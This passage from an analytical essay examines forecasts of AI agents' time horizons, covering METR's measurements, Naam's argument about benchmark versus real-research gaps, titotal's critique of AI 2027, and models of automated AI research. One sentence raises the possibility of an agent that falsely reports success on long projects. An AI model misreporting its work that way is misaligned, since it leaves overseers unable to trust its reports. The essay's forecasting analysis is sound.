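The 50% horizons are fairly close to the measured bands, but the 80% horizons lie far outside them and are much less certain. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. On the October curve, tasks would have to be nearly 40 times as long for success to fall from 79% to 25% through length alone, which gives a sense of how much the kind of work matters.

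### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's measurements greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the error is growing. Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who predicted early on that solar power would become cheap, had already questioned the idea of rapid self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026).

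His calculation compares two 80% horizons, the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The first is the horizon he predicts METR would measure for a model, based on the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score, and the past relation between ECI scores and METR's measurements. The second is the horizon of the company's agents, which he estimates from the company's own data. The ratio is the first horizon divided by the second.

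| Source of the benchmark-based 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Leading ECI score on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The internal horizons can be calculated from the last row. Its benchmark-based horizon is 26.7 hours, or about 1,600 minutes. Dividing by 133 gives 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is fairly close to the 16 minutes implied by the two published bands. If the first row uses the same internal horizons, the matching models should have had benchmark horizons of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

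Naam explains the gap between benchmarks and real work in the familiar terms of messiness and selection. He argues that benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and that real work contains few of them. As evidence that the gap is widening, he points out that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

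### How well the ratios hold up

Naam lists three replies to his argument: the ECI may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some delegated tasks may be impossible.

The reply about the ECI holds for the largest ratios. The index does not measure time horizons, so converting a very high score into one means extrapolating a relation that METR's older tasks could not test above about 16 hours. The new tasks allow a more direct check. Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter, which suggests an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours for the best public model in November. Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours for the leading model in September, about four to six times too long. But the 6.2 and 6.6 hours he used for his ratios of 33 and 41 fall within that range, so the reply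 does not rule out a gap of about thirtyfold at 80% reliability.

Anthropic's lead could also explain part of the larger ratios, which compare the best model from any company with data from OpenAI and Google. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because each compares a company's model with the same company's work. Anthropic's own gap might be smaller, but outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish figures like OpenAI's.

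Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for Naam because he uses 80% horizons. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in someone else's system, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong, but METR tries to remove such tasks from its benchmark. If a tenth of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the October slope, that would cut its 80% horizon to about a third, while its 50% horizon would fall by less than 30%. If a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

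So the 50% horizons are probably the better ones to compare. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data, though the model with the 27-hour horizon may not be the one OpenAI's researchers were using. Differences in context could explain the whole gap. If the classifier's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, while METR's times are for newcomers, Kwa and colleagues' factor of 5 to 18 would produce a gap of about this size. The gap would still matter to a company that wants to replace experienced staff.

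METR gives every model the same tasks, but researchers change what they delegate as agents improve, which is a problem at both reliability levels. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks as 2026 went on. A three-hour task from October may therefore have been harder than one from March, so the published success rates probably understate how much the agents improved. Researchers also keep work that they expect agents to fail at, and high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August, so the rates probably overstate how good agents are at research in general.

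That weakens the claim that the gap is widening, and so does the claim's dependence on which reliability level is used. Between March and October, the 80% horizon from OpenAI's bands grew by about 30%, while METR's trend of one doubling every 3.6 months implies growth by a factor of 3.9, so the gap at 80% would have tripled. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, so the gap at 50% widened only by about half. Both calculations rest on two success rates for each month, and a change of a few percentage points in those rates would be enough to turn the second result from a widening gap into a steady one. Naam's evidence that agents are unreliable on real research tasks is quite convincing, but his evidence that their performance on those tasks is falling steadily further behind their benchmark results is much weaker.

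### Work that is easy to check

METR's horizons are also too short for some real work, which a single ratio between benchmarks and real work hides. In Redwood Research's analysis of very large software tasks, Ryan Greenblatt separates software that is easy and cheap to verify from everything else. For easily and cheaply verified software tasks that need no new ideas, he estimated that the 50% horizon in March 2026 was already between a month and several years, around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter.

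The difference arises because an agent can correct its own mistakes when its work is easy to check. It writes a large set of tests, then revises its program until they pass. A bad decision shows up as a failed test and the agent fixes it, so mistakes seldom ruin the whole project. Easy checking also lets developers train a model on such tasks, but Greenblatt thinks the model gains more from checking its own work while it is running. In his view, agents do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only the developers can check during training, and the further drop to tasks that nobody can easily check is smaller.

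He tested this with his own scaffold. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, the agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low and some features were missing. They made much less progress on an AI research problem that was also easy to check but that people had already optimized well. He estimated their progress on it at between a few days and a little over a week of a strong professional's work. They spent most of their time adjusting details and were poor at finding ideas or choosing between them.

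Easy checking is therefore not enough for agents to do well on a task that needs ideas. METR (2026) raised a similar doubt in July, that agents might solve many textbook problems on AI research benchmarks without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading companies use. Greenblatt expects agents to be best suited to building well-specified internal tools and fast implementations of known designs. Most other research at AI companies requires either an expensive experiment to check the result or good judgement to interpret it.

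Greenblatt also estimated the gap that concerns Naam. He thought that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap was not growing rapidly. OpenAI's later figures point to a larger gap even at 50%. Despite the problems with the classifier, those figures deserve more weight than Greenblatt's impression because they come from a record of actual sessions.

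### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update included tasks that test judgement directly. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Neither result gives a time horizon, and the first is hard to use in a forecast because a score of zero cannot show whether models are improving. It does show that models that complete day-long programming tasks could not do something METR's researchers do as part of their jobs. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

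METR had been moving in this direction for some time. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 used Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a benchmark of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026).

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test from Anthropic, measures one part of research judgement. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team used these ratings to build 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong preferences. The team estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred choice about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, a little more than a third of the way from chance (50%) to the human level. With only 92 pairs, sampling error alone could move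 the model's score by about ten points in either direction, so the score is clearly below the human level but less clearly above chance.

Judging research proposals is close to what forecasters mean by research taste. An agent that picks the wrong project wastes the whole experiment, even if it carries the project out perfectly. A researcher can compensate by choosing the project and leaving the rest to the agent, which is roughly how OpenAI describes its own practice. This arrangement makes existing researchers faster but still depends on them.

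### A fixed delay or a slower rate

METR's study of different domains left open whether benchmarks and real work differ by a constant factor or in their growth rates. Its data include both kinds of gap between domains. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At about four months per doubling, that is 21 to 27 months, which is consistent with METR's finding that computer use was about two years behind and improving at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved several times more slowly, so it kept falling further behind the software trend.

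Real research probably contains both patterns. The similar trends on messy and tidy tasks, and the 2.6-fold growth in OpenAI's 50% horizon, suggest that agents' performance on well-defined research tasks follows the benchmarks with a delay, and perhaps improves slightly more slowly. But Greenblatt thinks that models' judgement, or taste, is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents, because it depends more on pretraining, where progress has been perhaps two to three times slower than overall. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. ErnestScribbler showed that METR's doubling time holds up well under reanalysis, but only for the kind of task that METR measures.

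If the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is a constant factor of 30, it equals log₂ 30, or about 4.9, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons on real work would reach any given length about 18 months after benchmark horizons do.

| Size of the gap | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (top of Greenblatt's range) | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
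| 12-fold (OpenAI's data at 50%) | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |
| 30-fold (near Naam's matched ratios) | 4.9 | 18 months | 34 months |
| 133-fold (Naam's ratio for the leading model) | 7.1 | 25 months | 49 months |

If the fast trend continues and horizons in real work are 30 times shorter than on benchmarks, they would reach a given length only a year and a half later. They would reach one work-month in early 2029 instead of September 2027, and one hundred work-years in the spring of 2032 instead of the autumn of 2030.

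A slower growth rate would cause a far longer delay than a shorter starting horizon alone. If horizons in real work started 30 times shorter and also doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, they would reach one work-month in mid-2031, a delay of nearly four years, and one hundred work-years in mid-2037, a delay of almost seven.

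## The shape of the curve: exponential, faster or levelling off

Most of the dates calculated so far assume exponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. Premise 4 only requires that horizons keep doubling, but the date for a distant target depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up or slow down. Growth could be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. It could also be logistic, following an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling.

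### What the measurements can rule out

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the horizons of the leading models released since 2019. The straight line fits badly. If it ran from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes, it would rise by about 18 minutes a year and put GPT-3's horizon at over 20 minutes in 2020, whereas METR estimated it at nine seconds.

A hyperbola reaches infinity at a fixed date. In its simplest form, the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left until that date, so it stays low for longer than the measured horizons did. A hyperbola through the same two models would reach infinity less than a day after o3's release and would give the first GPT-4 a horizon of six seconds, whereas METR measured four to five minutes. The exponential fits far better, with an R² of at least 0.96 (a perfect fit has an R² of 1).

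This comparison rules out only the simplest alternatives. Kwa and colleagues considered a curve whose growth rate rises exponentially, but decided against fitting it. Such a curve includes the plain exponential as a special case, so it can always match the data at least as well. With only 12 leading models, the extra flexibility would mostly fit noise. The comparison also stops in early 2025. When METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the long-run trend became slightly less straight.

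A ceiling is even harder to rule out. If *E* is the horizon that exponential growth would give and *L* is the ceiling, then

logistic horizon = E / (1 + E/L)

Suppose the time horizon has a ceiling of 270 hours. When exponential growth would give 27 hours, the logistic curve gives 24.5, and no existing test could detect that difference. Three doublings later, the exponential would give 216 hours and the logistic curve 120. The slowdown becomes obvious only when the horizon is near half its ceiling. A forecaster also can't find the ceiling by fitting a logistic curve early. METR explains that small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

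### Doublings that get shorter

Eli Lifland recalls that the forecast published with AI 2027 gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower (AXRP podcast interview, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*). In the superexponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

That assumption has a dramatic consequence. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the second takes 0.9*T*, the third 0.81*T*, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is

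T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10*T*, so even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and first doubles in 3.6 months, it becomes infinite after 36 months, in November 2029.

| Doublings | Horizon | Time if each doubling takes 3.6 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
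|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 work-months | 18 months | 14.7 months |
| 10 | 14 work-years | 36 months | 23.4 months |
| 20 | 14,000 work-years | 72 months | 31.6 months |
| 40 | 15 billion work-years | 144 months | 35.5 months |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Never | 36 months |

The choice of curve hardly affects the forecast for near targets, but it matters more for distant ones. On the faster curve, AI would reach a time horizon of one work-month in August 2027 instead of September, and one hundred work-years in early 2029 instead of autumn 2030.

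The size of the reduction in doubling time matters just as much. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after six years. With a 1% reduction, this takes 30 years, and over the next few years the curve would be very hard to distinguish from an exponential.

### Why later doublings might be easier

Kwa and colleagues also expect AI to reach an infinite time horizon eventually. An AI would have an infinite 50% horizon if it could do everything human experts can, with at least a 50% success rate however long the task takes them. This would not require unlimited ability. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point before such an AI arrives. Lifland thinks a sudden jump from exponential growth to infinity is unlikely, and expects doubling times to get shorter first.

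The argument depends on METR's method, under which an agent's horizon is infinite only if its success rate stays above 50% on tasks of every length. If the rate eventually falls below 50% as tasks get longer, the horizon is finite, even for an AI that beats people at every length. The original AI 2027 forecast acknowledged this. The argument also doesn't establish that doubling times are already getting shorter, since an exponential trend could hold for another decade before growth speeds up.

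Lifland's other reason is that each increase in task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks may require many new pieces of knowledge. Someone who can complete a hundred-year project can already plan, notice mistakes and change approach, so a five-hundred-year project may need few additional skills. Getting better at these general skills also helps at many points in a long task. The forecast suggested that going from a week to a year might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week. Each jump is five to six doublings, so a 10% reduction per doubling gives roughly that ratio.

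This is plausible for people, but less clearly so for language models, which learn from examples. The internet has many tutorials for programming tasks that take an afternoon, but few complete records of how someone spent a year on a difficult system. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis also provides some evidence against it. They found that, within the range METR has measured, each doubling of task length beyond 30 minutes added about as much difficulty as the one before. But Lifland's intuition is mainly about tasks that take months or years, for which there are almost no data.

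### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the AI 2027 forecast. One of the main objections was that the 10% curve produces an early date almost regardless of the evidence used. The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the percentage by which each later doubling time shrinks, not on the starting horizon.

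In the example above, suppose today's best models had a horizon of 27 seconds instead of 27 hours. That would delay the hundred-work-year target by three and a half years with a constant doubling time, but by less than seven months with the 10% curve. A Reddit user tried something similar with the forecast's code, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

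The forecast had also fixed the reduction in each doubling time at 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty, although this was one of its most important numbers. On top of the shrinking doubling times, it assumed that AI would speed up AI research. titotal found that the combined median curve did not match past horizons. When extended back in time, the research part implied that AI progress was at least 60% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI assistance made it only 3% to 30% faster.

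One of the forecast's arguments for faster growth was actually a reason to expect slower growth. The argument was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but this makes progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it was. If a company finishes two models 24 months apart, but releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only 18 months apart and progress looks a third faster. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

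A superexponential curve can fit the past data if its parameters are better chosen. titotal got a good fit with a reduction of 8.4%, then fitted a different faster-than-exponential curve about equally well. By 2030, the first curve gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months. This is a more serious problem than the original curve's poor fit, which a forecaster can fix, because past data can't settle which of the two curves to use.

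Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to correct several of them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. Lifland had also prepared a revision that treated the percentage reduction as uncertain and allowed the acceleration to start later. In the version he preferred, the median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, about two years later than before. titotal welcomed the added uncertainty but saw no reason for a delayed start.

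In the group's later model, each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last, rather than fewer months, so a slowdown in investment also slows the horizon's growth. Lifland now gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, with a wide range for its strength. He set that range mostly by judging how much harder one jump in task length seemed than another, and gave some weight to past data. In the AXRP interview, he calls the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. He also says his belief that growth will eventually be superexponential is not very sensitive to past data. That is reasonable for a claim about the distant future, but it means METR's chart offers little support for any particular date on which the horizon becomes infinite.

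AI 2027's published chart predicted faster progress than METR's early estimates showed. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post about GPT-5 noted that the chart's superexponential line reached an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 63 minutes, nearly two doublings short of four hours. This is stronger evidence against the chart than against the forecast, because titotal had already shown that the forecast's code did not produce that line.

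### A constant chance of failure

Curve fitting describes how horizons have grown but doesn't explain why. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Long tasks would then be harder simply because they contain more steps at which something can go wrong.

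Radioactive atoms follow the same rule, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In general,

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* the 50% horizon. Setting the probability to 80% gives *t* = 0.32*h*, so every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's published estimates make this easy to test.

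| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 77 seconds | 37 seconds | 0.15 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 63 minutes | 0.07 |

All four ratios are well below 0.32. Agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, given how well they do at long ones.

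Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts that the original model was probably wrong. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that a different curve fits better:

probability of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.67. At that value, the chance falls by about 20% each time the agent gets twice as far into the task.

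An agent's overall failure rate would fall as attempts went on even if its rate on each task stayed constant, provided some tasks were much easier than others. Attempts at the hard tasks would fail early, so most of those still running after an hour would be on tasks the agent does well. The falling rate therefore doesn't establish that agents become steadier once they have settled into a task. GPT-5 either always passed or always failed most tasks near its horizon, which fits the explanation that tasks differ in difficulty.

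*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead explains the data by treating an attempt like a chess game between the agent and the task, with the task's length as the opponent's strength. In the simplest version, the agent's chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *h* is its 50% horizon and *t* is the task's length. This makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the ratios for o3 and GPT-5 but still too high.

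The choice between these models affects forecasts of when agents will be highly reliable. Suppose an agent succeeds at some task half the time and a company needs it to succeed 99% of the time. Under the half-life model, the agent's 50% horizon must become 69 times longer, which takes about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. On METR's fitted curve for GPT-5, it must become about 290 times longer, which takes nearly 30 months at the same rate.

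Lifland expects these curves to flatten as AI approaches the point where a task's length no longer matters. In the interview he said this did not seem to be happening yet. Opus 4.6's very low ratio is weak evidence of a flatter curve, because METR had so few long tasks by then.

### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

Step-by-step failure also explains how horizons can grow quickly while models seem to improve only slightly. Akshit Sinha and colleagues worked through the arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, then the number of steps it can complete half the time is

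ln 0.5 / ln p

If any wrong step fails the whole task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps. A test of single steps would show an improvement of only half a percentage point, even though the agent can now complete tasks twice as long. At 99.9%, the length rises to 693 steps.

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, and the shape of the curve depends on how the error rate falls. If researchers remove half of the remaining errors every few months, the horizon grows exponentially. If they instead remove a fixed amount, say a tenth of a percentage point a month from an initial 1%, the horizon doubles in five months, reaches ten times its starting length in nine and becomes infinite in ten. If the error rate can't fall below 0.1%, perhaps because some instructions are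 ambiguous, the horizon levels off at 693 steps. METR's nearly straight line suggests that the error rate has fallen by a roughly constant percentage each year. Progress often follows this pattern when the easiest mistakes disappear first, but the pattern may not continue.

Real agents can also recover from mistakes. An agent that repairs nine out of ten errors has a tenth of the effective error rate, and so ten times the horizon, even if it makes just as many errors. Kwa and colleagues saw this kind of improvement when they sorted failed attempts by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only two of 32 by OpenAI's later o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, though its failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's.

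Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when the text they are working from already contains mistakes they made earlier. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it. The effect would make failure more likely as a task goes on, the opposite of the pattern Hamilton found in METR's data. Differences between tasks, or agents' ability to repair mistakes, may outweigh this effect.

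### Was the speed-up a one-time boost?

Horizons began to grow faster around the time developers started using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long series of actions. Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility that this brought a one-time boost, and that growth would slow once developers had collected the easiest gains. They thought such training was more likely to raise the growth rate overall. Still, there is a good economic argument for a one-time boost, because developers could scale up reinforcement learning cheaply only while it was a small part of the cost of training.

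Even temporarily faster growth in time horizons would bring later milestones forward. Over two years, horizons would double 6.7 times with a 3.6-month doubling time and 3.4 times with a seven-month one. If growth then returned to the seven-month pace, horizons would stay about nine times longer than the old trend implied and reach each later length nearly two years sooner.

Epoch AI found the acceleration mostly where reinforcement learning works best, which gives this explanation some support. But the one test that showed no acceleration had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

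METR's 80% horizons look more like a slowdown. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, less than ten months apart, the 50% horizon rose from 92 minutes to 14.5 hours, doubling about every three months. The 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes to 63, doubling about every six months. Agents quickly became able to complete long tasks some of the time, but their reliability improved at close to the old pace. The comparison mixes two versions of METR's tasks, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 are very uncertain, so the 80% figures are worth watching but don't prove a slowdown.

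The November 2026 results count against a slowdown so far. Kinniment and colleagues found a 3.6-month doubling time well after the first large expansion of reinforcement learning. The 27-hour horizon is weaker evidence. Cotra calculated in January that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and 27 hours is only about half a doubling above that. The two figures are also based on different tasks, so the fitted growth rate deserves more weight.

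Evidence from inside Anthropic also counts against the idea that the boost is running out. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period already included much of the industry's expansion of reinforcement learning. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with AI research, and that help could keep growing as models improve. Kwa and colleagues had expected substantial automation of research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which is about where they are now.

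The measurements through 2026 still cannot separate a lasting acceleration from a single change of pace. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to 27 hours takes 15.6 doublings, and it took about 93 months. If each doubling took 6% less time than the last, and the latest took 3.6 months, the whole series would have taken 91 months. A constant seven-month doubling time that fell to 3.6 months in mid-2025 would also take 93. The two explanations give very different forecasts:

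| Date | Horizon if doublings keep taking 3.6 months | Horizon if each takes 6% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| November 2028 | 1.4 work-years | 6.7 work-years |
| November 2029 | 14 work-years | 1,200 work-years |
| Summer 2031 | About 700 work-years | Infinite |

In November 2027 the two horizons would differ by less than half, which is well within the error bars on METR's recent estimates. A year later they would differ by a factor of about five. That difference should be large enough to detect, but only if METR can find tasks that take people several years.

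## The horizon at which AI research could be automated

Premise 6 is that AI can do AI research once its horizon passes some length. Even if forecasters agree on a curve, they have to decide what that length is. They usually start with coding, the part of research that AI does best, and ask what horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need. Proposed lengths range from a month to a century, and the AI Futures Project now prefers to forecast from a different measure.

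### How long is long enough?

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three work-years to one. The AI Futures Project gave "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6" as the reason. METR's first estimate of that model's 80% horizon was 63 minutes, so the new threshold was still almost 11 doublings away. Kokotajlo had seen an AI do one-hour tasks fairly reliably and imagined what one with a horizon 1,900 times longer could do. This is a sensible way to guess, but nobody can check the result yet. The revision brought his threshold 1.6 doublings closer, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he adopted in the same update.

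METR's tasks differ from an engineer's job in one way that lowers the horizon an AC would need and another that raises it. METR times one person working alone, but a company can split up much of its software work. If agents can do the splitting, as Cotra expects for many projects, an AC might need a horizon of only a few work-weeks. METR also times people who are new to the code. If horizons on a company's own work are 12 times shorter, as OpenAI's data suggested, an AI with a horizon of one work-year on METR's tasks would have a horizon of only one work-month on the company's work.

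Software tasks also vary too much for a single time horizon to describe them all. In Redwood Research's analysis, Ryan Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet he gave a chance of slightly under 30% that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, two years later.

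Some of what engineers contribute has little to do with task length. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thinks that "epistemics and alignment" could be the bottleneck for an automated coder (AC). An agent that finishes year-long projects but sometimes falsely reports success would still need engineers to check its work.

The threshold also depends on the shape of the curve. A forecaster who thinks very long tasks need few new skills can require a hundred-year horizon without delaying the date much, because the last doublings happen quickly. Someone who thinks every doubling is equally hard would be requiring far more ability with the same threshold. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that switching between these views changes what he takes a horizon to mean, and therefore which horizon he would require.

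### What the choice does to the date

Starting from a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon must double 6.2 times to reach one work-year (2,000 hours). That takes about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 43 months at seven. The 80% rows below start from 5.4 hours because the 80% horizon is usually about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Horizon an AC would need | Doublings | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
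|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year at 50% | 6.2 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| Ten work-years at 50% | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |
| One work-month at 80% | 5.0 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| One work-year at 80% | 8.5 | June 2029 | November 2031 |
| Three work-years at 80% | 10.1 | November 2029 | October 2032 |
| One hundred work-years at 80% | 15.2 | June 2031 | September 2035 |

The forecast date depends most on the required horizon, as long as forecasters take both a month and a century seriously. Requiring a century instead of a month delays the date by three years at the fast pace and six at the slow one. If forecasters could narrow the requirement to between one and ten work-years, the dates would differ by only a year at the fast pace, and the doubling time would matter more. Slowing the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven delays a one-year horizon at 50% by 21 months and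 a ten-year horizon by 32. The starting value matters least. If METR's 27-hour estimate is twice the true value, every date in the table moves later by one doubling time.

### Benchmarks and gaps

The forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025 used two methods to avoid relying on the horizon alone. The first extended the horizon trend to a chosen threshold. The second, "benchmarks and gaps", began with RE-Bench, the seven machine-learning research problems that METR also uses in its horizon measurements. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human results on those problems. Then they listed what a superhuman coder would have to do that RE-Bench doesn't test, such as working on much longer projects, handling large codebases, working without a score to aim at and coordinating several connected projects. It would also need the specialised skills of a leading AI company's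 staff and have to work cheaply and fast.

The forecast added together guesses of how long AI would take to close each gap, included an allowance for unforeseen gaps, and adjusted the total for AI's help with research along the way. A list of gaps describes an engineer's job much better than a single horizon does. But most of the gaps had hardly any trend data, so the forecast relied on several smaller guesses instead of one large one.

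### The AI Futures Model up to the Automated Coder

The project's next model, published in December 2025, simulates a feedback loop. A company's human coders and AI agents supply coding labour. That labour, along with compute for experiments, produces better algorithms, which raise the effective compute of the next AI. The more capable AI then takes over a larger share of the coding tasks, which adds to the coding labour. The AI Futures Project runs the simulation many times with different parameter values to get a range of dates.

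The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 105% instead of the usual 100%. With a ceiling of 100%, AI would approach full automation of coding but never reach it. The extra five points ensure that AI can do every coding task at some level of ability. In the original version, the horizon trend determined that level.

With Eli Lifland's median estimates, the new model put the superhuman coder, the older and harder milestone, in December 2031. The horizon method from AI 2027 had put it in January 2027. About two of the five years of delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Each improvement in software efficiency tends to make the next one harder to find, so the boost from faster research fades. The old model had assumed that doubling the speed of research would permanently double the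 growth rate of software efficiency. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before the milestone. The rest of the delay came in roughly equal parts from revised parameters, slower expected growth in compute and staff, and a new limit on compute for experiments.

The model was still very sensitive to the horizon trend. When Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential curve with a plain exponential and changed nothing else, the predicted arrival of the AC moved five years later, to 2034. An exponential with the faster doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

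### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original horizon study, thought that the AI Futures Model was too complex and too dependent on the horizon. His alternative for METR, published in February 2026, has eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves the horizon out. It assumes that AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks in AI research and development so quickly that they take no time, while people do the rest. The same staff then get through more work:

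uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

At *f* = 50% the uplift is 2, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. The fraction rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve, which Kwa's model describes by

f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)^v

where *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks and *v* sets how quickly automation follows from greater ability. Software efficiency *S* then grows at the rate

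(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa chose cautious assumptions: AI never automates everything, the model leaves out superexponential growth in the horizon, and plentiful AI work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of human work on another. The values of *v* and β affect the date most. Both come from educated guesses, and Kwa couldn't test the model against the past because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

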